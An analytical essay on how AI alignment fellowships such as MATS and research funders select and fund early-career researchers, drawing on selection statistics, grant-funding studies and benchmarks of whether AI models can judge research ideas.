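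No large programme could have three experts each spend five hours talking to every applicant. For the 1,059 people who applied to MATS mentors in summer 2026, this would take about 16,000 hours, or eight years of one person's full-time work. Interviewing only the 189 people whom mentors ranked would take less than a year and a half, but the programme would already have rejected most of the possible Connectors by other means before the interviews began. No one has shown that the experts would agree, either. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study disagreed about proposals even after discussing them. Long conversations may also favour applicants who argue the way the experts do.

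Several interviewees at growing organisations had noticed that people with strong vision and taste tended to be worse at compromise. This may be true of researchers in general, but hiring alone could also produce the pattern, since employers seldom interview anyone who lacks both taste and the ability to compromise.

### A shortage of supervisors

In the 23 interviews MATS held in late 2025, employers' main difficulty was a lack of senior people. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations with money to spend still turned promising candidates away. They looked for people who could work with little supervision, and felt they could not risk a bad hire.

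Having worked with a candidate, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had, was the strongest hiring signal, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Interviewees also described taste as the ability to find promising directions, keep a project to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. An employer can see how well someone limits a project and sets priorities even when the problem is assigned, which may be why working together seems so informative.

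Demand for Iterators remained strong, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the routine experiments. The study summarises what interviewees told MATS, without any check on whether their hiring methods worked. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* also describes experienced managers as scarce, and suggests that people drawn to AI safety usually want to do research themselves. The article relies heavily on the views of Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, so it is only partly independent of the study.

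Employers may want different researchers from those the field needs. A small organisation usually exists to pursue its founder's idea, so a researcher with a different idea would be a distraction, even if that idea were better. One reader of the 2024 report compared asking organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. MATS itself suggested in 2025 that training people who set research agendas might be more valuable than adding staff to existing agendas.

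There is also a good case for training Iterators. yams and colleagues saw many aspiring Connectors but few who were ready to lead, and expected experienced Iterators to grow into the role. MATS therefore decided in 2024 to favour Iterators in its selection. This approach depends on people developing strategic taste while carrying out other people's projects. Otherwise, the field will have many skilled researchers who rely on others to choose their problems.

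### What each method can show

Selectors pay very different prices for their evidence, and the expensive methods are not always better at revealing strategic taste.

| Method | What the selector observes | Main cost | Evidence of strategic taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding test | Speed and accuracy on a set task | A few hours of the applicant's time | None |
| Publications | Finished research | The time to read it properly | Some, if the applicant chose the problem |
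| Trusted reference | A colleague's impression, often over months | A conversation | Only what the colleague saw |
| Mentor's task | A proposal, or several hours of research | Unpaid work, and time to mark it | Some, if the applicant chose the question |
| Four-week trial | Daily work in the employer's own setting | A month of pay and supervision | Little, if the employer sets the project |
| Three-month fellowship | One project, nearly from start to finish | At least $43,200 per fellow at MATS, plus the mentor's time | Little, if the mentor supplied the problem |
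| Structured mentor evaluation | Ratings of several named qualities | Perhaps an hour after a fellowship | Only if the fellow made real choices |

Coding tests are easy to run, but many MATS applicants score too high for the results to distinguish between them. According to yeedrag, the average is about 540 out of 600 and most applicants with full marks are rejected, while some people yeedrag knows got in with 480 or 500.

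Coding scores also failed to predict mentors' overall ratings of admitted fellows, as described earlier. In all three cohorts, MATS found that coding scores correlated negatively with mentors' ratings of commitment to the mission (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). Weak coders may have been admitted because they were obviously committed to AI safety, which could explain these correlations. The test is therefore a poor way to rank fellows, but that doesn't mean a programme could admit people who can't code.

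An applicant's publication record is a somewhat better signal. In MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, reviewers' scores for this record were the most consistent predictor of both mentors' ratings and later publications. But people who have published before are likely to publish again, whether or not their topics are important.

Even the whole application predicts mentors' ratings only weakly. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that it explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in three cohorts, although theTL;DR gives the figure as less than 25%. These figures are probably too high, because a model with many predictors also fits noise. In the third cohort, which had 55 fellows, nine useless predictors would explain about 17% of the variation on average.

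The ratings also don't measure strategic taste. Mentors rated domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but not choice of problem. Even if an application predicted all four ratings perfectly, selectors might still learn nothing about which problems a fellow would choose alone.

The taste exercise comes closer, because it asks applicants to evaluate a research direction. MATS found that mentors ranked 47% of the applicants who exceeded expectations on it and 12% of those who fell below. In pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked one had the higher score 63% of the time, about the same as for the composite grade. Mentors who saw the scores may have been influenced by them, and MATS had no ratings of these fellows' performance when it ran the analysis. The exercise is also vulnerable to cheating. MATS flagged 24 people for misusing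 AI tools, and their average score matched that of the highest group.

A mentor's own task can be a better test if applicants choose the question themselves. An applicant with 12 hours must find a question small enough to finish and interesting enough to be worth reading about. The mentor can then ask which other questions the applicant considered. But long tasks favour people with free time, and an applicant's choice of a 12-hour project may be a poor guide to how well they would choose a two-year one.

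### Short trials and long fellowships

Some of the employers interviewed in 2025 wanted four-week trials purely for hiring. They thought these would let them assess four or five times as many people, though it would mean giving up the research that a longer fellowship produces.

Watching more people for less time can lead to a better hire, even if a month reveals less about each person. Suppose an employer wants to hire one person and can watch either ten people for three months each or 45 people from an equally strong pool for one month each. The top performer among 45 will usually be further above average than the top performer among ten. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the one-month trials lead to a better hire as long as their validity is at least 70% of that of the three-month trials. The advantage shrinks if the ten were already the strongest of the 45.

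A month-long trial could easily meet that standard for coding, communication and tactical taste, since a researcher makes many small decisions in four weeks. It could hardly do so for strategic taste, because a candidate with an assigned project doesn't choose the direction, and if the candidate does choose it, the month will end before anyone knows whether the choice was good.

Three months may not be enough either. Employers told MATS that fellowship projects often end too soon to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. The extension gives better evidence of this, because a fellow who has finished the mentor's project may have to choose the next one. The programme could then ask the fellow to propose three possible projects, as suggested earlier for work samples. It would still have only one major decision per fellow to judge, though many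 fellowships provide none.

Employers also wanted mentors to complete a standard evaluation at the end of the fellowship, covering taste, speed, communication and independence. They found ordinary academic references of little use because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A mentor who has supervised 20 fellows can at least compare each fellow with the others.

Asking mentors to rate each quality separately doesn't guarantee that they judge each one separately, though. In the MATS data, a single overall impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation in mentors' ratings across the four qualities. A rating for taste would probably also reflect the mentor's general opinion. It would help to ask mentors which ideas the fellow proposed, which ones the fellow dropped before the mentor told them to, and what happened to each. An employer could then form a separate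 opinion of the fellow's taste.

### References and the network

In the summer 2026 MATS round, mentors were much more likely to rank applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of these applicants and 7.2% of the others. Applicants with such a referee made up 11% of all applicants but 26% of those ranked.

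Some of this advantage is surely deserved, since people who have already worked in the field tend to be better prepared. But having a referee at a safety organisation predicted selection better than performance. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows from an earlier cohort. Mentors rated those with such a referee 7.65 out of 10 on average, and the rest 7.31. In a smaller group of 59, knowing the type of referee did not improve predictions based on other review scores.

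This comparison includes only admitted applicants, so it may understate how much a trusted reference reveals about applicants in general. The figures also record only where the referee worked, and a detailed account from someone who watched the applicant choose between problems could be far more informative.

Newcomers can get stuck because they need to work with a known researcher to get a reference, but the usual way to work with one is to win a place for which a reference helps. In an interview with Jacob Haimes, Kidd says that MATS tries to widen access by giving other programmes the names of good mentors it has no room for. He also mentions programmes such as SPAR, which offers part-time remote mentoring, often by MATS alumni.

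People in the same network decide who selects the researchers. Kidd calls MATS's method a "chain of trust". MATS couldn't judge every research direction itself, so it assembled a group of experts, modelled on the people its main funder would have consulted. About 30 advisers now help choose the mentors, and the mentors choose the fellows. For one summer programme, 275 people applied to be mentors and MATS rejected about 80% of them.

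Deferring to experts is sensible when nobody can measure the outcome. But if the advisers share a mistaken view of what matters, they will tend to choose mentors who share it, and those mentors will tend to choose fellows who share it too. When an employer later asks for a reference, the referee and the candidate may agree because both were selected for holding that view. MATS reduces this risk by reserving some mentor places for less popular directions, but it also decides which of those directions get the places.

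### What a job placement measures

Fellowships often judge themselves by how many alumni get jobs in the field. Placements are easy to count, and being hired is evidence of skill. But an organisation that needs Iterators will hire Iterators, so a high placement rate mainly shows that a programme supplies the researchers current employers want. Someone who spends two years alone on a neglected problem may count as a failure by this measure, even if the problem turns out to be important.

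A placement is also weak evidence that the fellowship made a difference. Kidd says that MATS picks the strongest applicants rather than those it could improve most, because it wants to bring capable people into leading roles quickly. Many of them might have found work in the field anyway. In MATS's survey of 123 alumni, respondents most often credited the programme with connections and a stronger CV, ahead of new skills. The survey was voluntary and probably attracted the more successful alumni. If their answers are typical, some placements result more from better access to employers than from better research.

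Kidd accepts that it is hard to know what would have happened without MATS. He has considered asking advisers to compare alumni papers in pairs and turning the results into a ranking like those used in chess. This would come closer to measuring importance than counting jobs does. But the advisers would be judging alumni whose mentors they chose, so a fairer version would include judges from outside that group.

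### The missing follow-up study

A programme could answer many of these questions by scoring people when they apply and tracking both those it accepts and those it rejects for several years. No alignment fellowship appears to have published such data. MATS's analysis comes closest, but it links applications to later performance only for the people MATS admitted.

Comparing people just above and just below the line for admission would show whether the fellowship itself helps, since their abilities should be similar. At MATS, a good comparison is between the last people on each mentor's list to get an offer and the first on the waiting list. About 63 people were on the waiting lists in summer 2026. The composite score that decides who can apply to mentors is a less useful cutoff, because mentors ranked almost nobody who had only just passed it, so people on both sides usually missed out on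 a place.

Suppose that three years later, 75% of the lowest-ranked fellows work in the field and 60% of people on the waiting lists do. A study would need about 150 people in each group, or roughly three cohorts, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if it had to correct for differences in ability near the admission cutoff.

Some people on the waiting lists will join another fellowship or get into MATS the next time, so the study would compare MATS with the next best option rather than with no programme. It would also provide little evidence about the strongest fellows, who are well above the admissions cutoff. The study would be very useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for 20 more places, but less useful for deciding whether MATS should exist, especially if a few exceptional fellows account for most of MATS's value.

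To study taste, the programme would need to follow applicants with a wide range of scores and see which problems they later chose. MATS already has a suitable group in the 369 people who took its taste exercise in 2026 and were not flagged for cheating. Mentors ranked only about a quarter of them. In three years, outside researchers could rate the problems these people had chosen for themselves, without knowing their scores or who had been a fellow.

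The ratings would be noisy, but the group is large enough to compensate. If the exercise has a correlation of 0.3 with the true quality of people's choices, and the panel's ratings have a reliability of 0.3, the observed correlation would be about 0.16. Detecting it would take about 290 people, so the study could lose a fifth of the group and still have a good chance of finding out whether the exercise works. The hard part of such a study is getting hundreds of people to take the same test before anyone knows how their careers will turn out, and MATS has already done that.

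## How to fund researchers who have little to show yet

A new alignment researcher who leaves a fellowship without a job offer often needs a grant. The funder then has to decide from a paper or two, a reference and a plan. It can choose based on the project or the person, draw lots among the applications that look sound, or give many small grants and renew those that go well.

| Method | What the funder must know | How it tends to fail |
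|---|---|---|
| Judge the project | Whether the problem matters and the plan will work | Experts disagree, and the researcher is tied to a plan that may turn out badly |
| Back the person | Whether the person will keep choosing well | Newcomers have almost no record, so luck and connections decide |
| Draw lots among sound applications | Only which applications are unsound | A mediocre proposal can win while a clearly better one loses |
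| Small grants, renewed on results | What early progress says about later work | Researchers choose problems that give quick results |

### Judging the project

Most science funders ask experts to score proposals and then fund the ones with the best scores. The experts agree so little that the outcome depends heavily on who does the scoring. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Haining Wang, 2026) describes an Australian analysis of how funding decisions would change with different reviewers. It estimated that 59% of the 620 funded applications would sometimes have been rejected, and that only 9% of all 2,705 applications would have been funded every time.

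Proposals just below the funding line may be about as good as those just above it. When the US government's economic stimulus briefly gave the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute extra money, the institute funded 165 projects that its ranking would normally have excluded, along with 458 that qualified as usual. According to Wang, the extra projects were shorter and cheaper, and there was no clear difference between the two groups in citations per million dollars. This suggests that the usual cutoff was not screening out many bad projects, though it doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good.

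Project grants can also discourage beginners from changing direction when they should. Someone who has promised a funder two years of work on a method may learn after three months that a simpler method does the job. It makes sense to stop, but the researcher may worry that stopping will hurt their chances of another grant. Wang cites evidence that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) penalises researchers at grant renewal for changing direction. If alignment funders do the same, they punish a decision that often takes good taste.

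### Backing the person

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds individual biomedical scientists and lets them choose what to study. The scientists in the best-known study of its funding had five-year terms and a fairly forgiving first review. NIH grants are usually shorter and fund a specified project.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards and relied on ordinary grants. It weighted the comparison group to match the HHMI investigators' earlier records more closely, then compared how each group's output changed. HHMI funding was associated with 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. The investigators also had 35% more flops, defined as papers that did worse than their least cited paper from before the appointment. Both increases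 are what one would expect if the investigators had started taking bigger risks.

The comparison can't show that freedom and patience were the cause, because HHMI also gave its investigators more money and prestige, and its selectors may have noticed promise that wasn't visible in earlier papers. Still, Wang calls this study the clearest evidence that a funding rule can raise the rate of exceptional work.

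HHMI's approach is harder to apply to newcomers. HHMI chose people who had already run laboratories and published important work, so it had far more evidence than a funder with two papers to read. Two papers are weak evidence about their author, as the estimates for physicists suggest, so a funder who backs newcomers will tend to rely on references, and therefore on whom the applicant already knows.

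An important advantage of funding a person is that the researcher has to choose the problem, so after a few years the funder has some evidence of their strategic taste. A grant for a project from somebody else's list provides hardly any such evidence.

### What a narrow win is worth

An early grant can affect a career long after the money is spent. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the later careers of applicants who scored just above and just below the cutoff for a Dutch grant of up to €250,000 for recent PhDs. The programme funds everyone above the cutoff, so these two groups should be almost equally good.

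| Outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the programme's mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won that grant | 10% | 26% |
| Became a full professor within 10 to 16 years | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, applicants who narrowly won the first grant received about €180,000 more in later grants than those who narrowly missed it. They had not become better scientists by any measure in the study. Both before and after the first competition, publications, citations and h-index rose smoothly with applicants' rank in it, with no jump at the funding line.

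Part of the gap arose because the losers stopped applying. Bol and colleagues found that the losers were no more likely than the winners to have left academia or moved abroad. The percentages in the table imply that, among those who applied for the mid-career grant, about 25% of the narrow losers won it, compared with 44% of the narrow winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still won 25% of the time, about 15% of all the narrow losers would have won, which closes roughly a third of the gap. The rest may come from reviewers being impressed by the first grant, or from the time and help it gave winners to write a better second proposal.

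*Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) seems to suggest the opposite. It compared junior American scientists who narrowly won a major NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. A near miss predicted a more than 10% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system. But among the near-miss scientists who remained, about 16.1% of papers were in the most cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

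Failure may have made the losers stronger, or they may have come out ahead only because the weakest of them had left. Wang, Jones and Wang tested the second explanation by removing the weakest winners until both groups had lost the same share of people, and the losers still came out ahead.

However, that correction is not enough if people decide whether to reapply partly by how well their work is going. Suppose there are 100 narrow winners and 100 narrow losers, and 40 people in each group do very well over the next few years. Sixty winners apply for another grant regardless of how their work went, so 24 of them have done very well. Only 40 losers apply again, and 30 of them have done very well, because people who were rejected once need more encouragement to try again. Among those who reapply, 75% of the losers have done very well and only 40% of the winners. Dropping the 20 weakest of these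 winners raises their figure to 60%, which is still lower than the losers' figure even though the two full groups did equally well.

The Dutch and American results can therefore both be right. Bol and colleagues followed everyone near the funding cutoff and found that a narrow win brought more money and better jobs but didn't improve the work. Wang, Jones and Wang looked at applicants who stayed in the competition, and the losers who stayed may have been more successful than those who left. Some of them may also have learned from the rejection.

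The largest test so far supports the explanation based on who reapplies. *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* summarises an analysis by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) of more than 100,000 applications to six funders in four countries. Early winners were more likely to win later grants at all six funders, mainly because they applied more often. Near the funding line, their advantage was much smaller than in the Dutch study. Near losers who reapplied had more citations than near winners, but RoRI attributes this mostly to selection and found little robust evidence that rejection improves researchers.

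A funder of new alignment researchers should therefore give little weight to whether an applicant has won a grant before, since that may reflect a difference of one place in another funder's ranking. The funder can also, with little effort, reduce the harm from its own close decisions by telling applicants who narrowly missed out how close they came. Bol and colleagues recommend this, and Vincent Traag, who led the RoRI study, also suggests bridge funding for talented people who were unlucky. This feedback may matter more in a field with only a few funders than in Dutch academia, since someone rejected by two of them may reasonably conclude that nobody wants their work.

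### Drawing lots

When reviewers can't tell which of two good proposals is better, a funder can choose between them by lottery. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the funders that have set a minimum standard and then drawn lots among the proposals that meet it. Feng (2026) reports in *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局*, a Chinese news article based on a *Nature* feature, that more than ten funders have used or tested some kind of partial lottery, with 11 new cases since 2022. The grants range from a few thousand dollars to over $1 million each.

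When a funder draws lots among all proposals above a threshold, one that barely passes can win while one that every reviewer thought was better gets nothing. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* discusses this flaw. The Swiss National Science Foundation mostly avoids it by using a statistical model to identify the proposals near the funding line that its reviewers can't reliably separate. It draws lots only among those and funds the clearly stronger ones outright.

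Trials of funding lotteries have so far mostly measured who applies and who wins. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications for the academy's small grants rose by about 70% after it introduced a lottery in 2022. About 60% of applicants pass the quality check and enter the draw. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage received 17% of awards, up from 11%, but their share of applications rose just as much, from 13% to 19%. The lottery seems to have changed the results mainly by attracting more applicants. At the Volkswagen Foundation, women's share of successful proposals rose from one in six to one in four under a partial lottery, bringing it into line with their share of applications.

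These results are encouraging for a field where people worry about relying on their own network, but they don't show whether the research was any better. The British Academy has extended its trial to 2028, partly because the first three years were too short to see what the grants achieved.

A German foundation that funds new ideas in university teaching has gone further and held a lottery before peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach et al., 2025) describes its 2024 round. Applicants submitted a summary of at most 1,500 characters. The foundation drew 500 of the 5,792 eligible applicants at random and invited them to write full proposals. It received 461 proposals, sent them to reviewers and funded 152.

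The lottery-first system saved a lot of work, because a full proposal took the applicant and collaborators about 72 hours and a summary took about 11. Luebber and colleagues estimate that the whole process cost €4.2 million in people's time, compared with €13.1 million if everyone who wanted to had written a full proposal. The second figure depends on applicants' guesses about whether they would have applied. About half of the applicants said they preferred the lottery-first system, but most expected conventional review to choose better projects.

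They were probably right about that. Suppose the reviewers' scores have a validity of 0.3. If reviewers had read all 5,792 proposals and chosen the best 152, the winners would have averaged about 0.70 standard deviations above the typical applicant. Choosing 152 from a random 461 reduces that average to 0.33. The foundation saved two thirds of the cost and gave up about half of the benefit of reviewing. That could be worthwhile when thousands of people apply, but most alignment funders could have somebody read every summary.

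Lotteries would also waste information if funders extended them too far down the ranking. Wang tested this with 10,625 papers that a leading machine learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. If the conference had been able to accept a few more, choosing those with the highest average scores would have been better than drawing lots at picking the papers that other researchers later cited most. This test was harsher on lotteries than real funding would be, because the draw included every rejected paper, not only those that had passed a quality check. Wang could trace later citations for only 70% of the papers.

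The same study casts doubt on "golden tickets", which let one enthusiastic reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given its reviewers such a vote since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. Wang ranked the rejected papers by how far the most favourable reviewer stood out from the others. The top papers in this ranking did about as well as a random draw, and finished 7.75 percentile points lower in citations than the papers with the best average scores. But Wang had to infer enthusiasm from scores, and a reviewer with only one ticket may choose more carefully than someone who gives a high mark. Citations are also a poor test of a rule meant to fund work on unfashionable problems.

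A lottery also lets a funder find out what its grants do, because it creates two groups that differ only by chance. If 60 sound applications arrive in each round and the funder picks 30 at random, after five rounds it would have 150 people in each group, about as many as the waiting-list study proposed for MATS would need.

Measuring whether these researchers' work mattered would be much harder, because alignment funders have no unit of benefit like those used in medicine. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding* sketches a trial that would compare funding by lottery with funding by committee in a British programme that evaluates medical treatments. The trial would count how many patients each set of projects helped and how many years of healthy life those patients gained.

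### Small grants, renewed on results

A funder that can't predict who will do well may be able to pay people to start and then look at their work. Suppose it has $3.5 million and 200 applicants, and two years of work costs $200,000 per person.

Under plan A, the funder ranks everyone on a first screen with a validity of 0.3 and gives the top 17 or 18, as many as it can afford, two years of funding upfront. Under plan B, it gives the top 40 on the same screen $50,000 each for six months. It then uses what it observes in that time as a second signal, with a validity of 0.5, and gives the best ten another $150,000 each. The first round costs $2 million and the second $1.5 million.

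The table measures quality in standard deviations above the average applicant. It assumes bell curves and unrelated errors in the two signals.

| Step | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants who get a first grant | 8.75% | 20% |
| Their average score on the first screen | 1.82 | 1.40 |
| Their average quality | 0.3 × 1.82 = 0.55 | 0.3 × 1.40 = 0.42 |
| Share renewed after six months | – | 25% |
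| Gain from the second signal | – | 0.47 × 1.27 = 0.60 |
| Average quality of those fully funded | 0.55 | 1.02 |

The second signal counts for 0.47 instead of 0.5 because the first screen has already made the 40 slightly more alike. The 1.27 is how many standard deviations above the mean the top quarter of a bell curve averages.

Plan B therefore ends up with researchers about twice as far above the average. Some of this advantage comes from being pickier, since plan B fully funds ten people instead of 17 or 18. But if plan A had also funded only ten, they would have averaged just 0.62, so most of the advantage comes from seeing people work.

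The comparison also makes plan B look better than it is, because $1.5 million of plan B's money goes to 30 people whose funding isn't renewed. If we weight everyone by the money they receive, average quality is 0.68 under plan B and 0.55 under plan A. Plan B is ahead on this measure only if the second signal has a validity of at least about 0.25.

Of the ten best applicants, plan A fully funds about 2.2 and plan B about 2.3. Plan B gives a first grant to about four of them but then fails to renew nearly half of those grants. For a funder who cares mainly about the very best people, plan B's advantage is that it spends less on everyone else and gives those four at least six months to attract another funder or an employer.

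These results depend on what the six-month review measures. Six months is long enough to see whether someone runs clean experiments and notices their own mistakes, but not whether they picked a good problem. Suppose a researcher's value depends equally on strategic taste (choosing good problems) and execution, that the two are unrelated, and that the review measures only execution. The review can still have an overall validity of 0.5. The ten people renewed would then have twice the average quality of the larger group in plan A, but slightly less strategic taste. They would be about 1.1 standard deviations above the average applicant at execution but only about 0.3 above at choosing problems, compared with 0.4 for the plan A group.

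Researchers who expect a review at six months would also have a good reason to choose problems that produce results in time for it. In 2023, for example, testing whether sparse autoencoders beat a simple linear probe would have been more useful than improving how accurately they reproduce a model's activity. But six months of that testing might have produced only one disappointing comparison, while improving the accuracy would have produced excellent results to show at the review.

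The HHMI results point to the same danger, since its investigators did their best work under a system that tolerated early failure. HHMI still reviewed them, but it waited longer and didn't insist on quick success. A funder of newcomers can't wait five years to find out whom to back, but it can decide what to reward. At six months it could ask which ideas the grantee tested and dropped, what changed their mind, and what they would now work on and why. A good reason to abandon the original plan should count in the grantee's favour. The funder would still be relying on opinions about strategic taste, which people disagree about, but it would at least be assessing that taste rather than quick success.

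Refusing to renew someone's grant also does more harm than refusing them at the start, because they may have left a job or a degree for the first grant. If the Dutch pattern holds, some of the 30 will stop applying, including perhaps one or two of the best. Three months of extra pay after a refusal would cost about $25,000 per person, or $750,000 for all 30, which would fund 15 first grants. A funder might do better to announce its decision early or let people apply again.

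### What alignment funders favour

Funders of independent researchers told yams and colleagues in 2024 interviews that they had plenty of talented applicants. They wanted more proposals in a few established directions, such as those in Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals or the agendas of MATS mentors, and fewer speculative new agendas. The interviewers took this to mean that funders preferred Iterators to Connectors.

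Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, followed this approach in its 2025 call for technical safety research. It listed 21 research areas and asked applicants to begin with a summary of up to 300 words. The Alignment Project, a fund the UK's AI Security Institute launched the same year, also published a list of problems it wanted people to work on, but drew them from fields as different as complexity theory and economics. This helps researchers from other disciplines start working on alignment without having to guess what it needs.

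The Survival and Flourishing Fund has instead asked several recommenders to estimate how valuable successive amounts of money would be to each applicant, and a computer program uses their answers to divide the budget. The process deliberately favours applicants whom at least one recommender is excited about over those whom everyone finds acceptable. This is close to a golden ticket, so Wang's results are a reason to check whether the lone enthusiasts turn out to be right. But recommenders who have to divide a limited sum probably think harder about their favourites than conference reviewers do.

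Funders have good reasons to prefer established directions when the applicant is new. They know what progress would look like, experienced people can notice if the project goes wrong, and a beginner's first original agenda is usually bad. But, as with assigned fellowship projects, a researcher can win three such grants in a row without anyone learning whether they can choose a problem. And if the list of established directions is wrong, everyone who followed it will have made the same mistake.

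A funder could spend most of its money on research areas it has listed and set aside perhaps a fifth for people who have finished one project well and want to choose the next themselves. The funder would then use the first grant to check a researcher's competence and the second to learn about their taste, without asking complete beginners for a new theory of alignment.

To learn whether any of this works, funders, like fellowships, have to follow up the people they reject. An alignment funder could record a forecast for every application and look up all the applicants three years later. It could also fund a few randomly chosen proposals below its funding cutoff in every round. Five of these grants at $50,000 each would take $250,000 of the $3.5 million budget, and the funder would learn something about its own judgement that it couldn't learn from any number of successful grants.

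## Whether AI models can judge research, and what that does to training

Alignment programmes and funders need many more opinions on research ideas than experienced researchers have time to give. An AI model can rate hundreds of ideas in an hour. If its ratings were any good, selectors could use it as an extra judge, and beginners could practise by comparing their own ratings with the model's.

A test of a model's research taste needs a standard for what counts as a right answer. TASTE, by Baig and colleagues, uses the opinions of safety researchers. The best model agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other people. Other tests use citations, experimental results, or what human researchers did next.

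### Predicting citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) treats the more cited of two papers as the better one. Its dataset contains 720,341 pairs of papers drawn from 2.1 million preprints. Both papers in a pair come from the same field and period, but one has far more citations. A model reads the two titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and picks a paper. It gets a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that earned rewards more likely.

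In a test on 1,000 pairs of papers, an answer counted only if the model gave it again when the two papers were shown in the opposite order. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model, scored 81.6% without this training. The trained model did equally well on papers from 2025, which were published after its training data ended.

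*TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) seems to contradict this. It ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how fast they gained citations in their first 15 months, then asked models to compare the ideas in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly. The test had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would do better.

The two tests gave models very different material. All 38 papers in TastyBench covered one narrow topic and had at least 20 citations, so they were harder to tell apart than Tong's pairs. TastyBench also left results out of its descriptions, whereas abstracts usually include them. When Gemini could read whole introductions and methods sections, which often discuss results, its ranking correlated at 0.525 with the real one. A researcher choosing a project has no results to read, so the 82.7% probably overstates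 how well Tong's model would choose projects.

A model can also predict citations by recognising what is popular. Suppose a quarter of the variation in papers' log citations comes from their real value, a quarter from fashion and half from luck. By the formula used earlier for agreement between judges, a model that used only fashion would pick the more cited of two random papers 67% of the time. A model that also used each paper's real value would do so 75% of the time. The first model would score nearly as well as the second, but it would not help a programme choose more valuable projects.

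Tong and colleagues ruled out the simplest versions of this problem, in which the model only recognises famous groups or popular subjects. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs of papers linked to the same academic and on pairs with closely matched topics. But two papers on the same subject can still differ in how fashionable their methods are. The model also picked the paper with more online attention 86.3% of the time. We would expect this if it had learned to recognise popularity, but good papers attract attention too.

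Fashion's influence on citations matters more when a citation judge is used to train another model. Tong and colleagues used theirs to train a model that proposes ideas, and a panel of three other AI models preferred its ideas to the untrained version's about four times in five, but nobody carried out the ideas. In Si and colleagues' study, experts also preferred the AI's ideas at first, but that preference disappeared once researchers had tried the ideas.

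### Predicting the results of experiments

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked which of two methods, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, would do better on most of the benchmarks, given a description of each. This question has a more objective answer, which they took from conference papers. They compared only methods tested in the same paper, so that the conditions were alike.

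They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of methods and gave it an agent that searches for related papers and summarises them. This system picked the winning method in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Its accuracy hardly depended on which method was newer, which suggests it wasn't simply picking the newer one, a shortcut that would often work because authors usually publish when their own method wins. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing methods did not lead the system to pick them either.

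Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. It may be better than that, because they marked an answer wrong if the model changed it when they swapped the order of the two methods. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25% under this rule.

The comparison with people used 45 of the harder pairs, all from language processing. Five researchers judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs, and the system was right for 29. Choosing the best person on each topic in hindsight raised the human score to 27. The seven-pair gap could easily be chance, so the results are weak evidence that the system beats experts, but they suggest that experts find the task extremely hard. Each expert agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if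 all five guessed at random.

Wen and colleagues also tried the system on 33 unpublished ideas from the project in which Si and colleagues paid researchers to carry out ideas. It was right about 21 of them. With so few ideas, its true accuracy could be between about 47% and 78%.

Specialised training may reduce the compute needed for this kind of forecasting. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on past results match or beat the leading general-purpose models.

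The leading models have also become much better at planning experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight research problems, with a separate AI agent to write the code and run the experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached a score comparable to that of the best human attempt in less than half the computing time. An attempt cost $282 on average with the model and $9,123 with an expert.

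Every problem in that test came with a clear score to improve, which alignment researchers seldom have. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from slightly better than the experts to about half as efficient. The experts had been able to see their scores, however, and four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop.

Choosing between possible experiments is closer to strategic taste, and *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) found less sign that models are skilled at it. Six models read seven new papers, proposed five small follow-up experiments at a time and ranked them. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI models judged the results. A model's top-ranked experiment was the one the judges valued most 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the first experiment it proposed did about as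 well, so the ranking may have added nothing.

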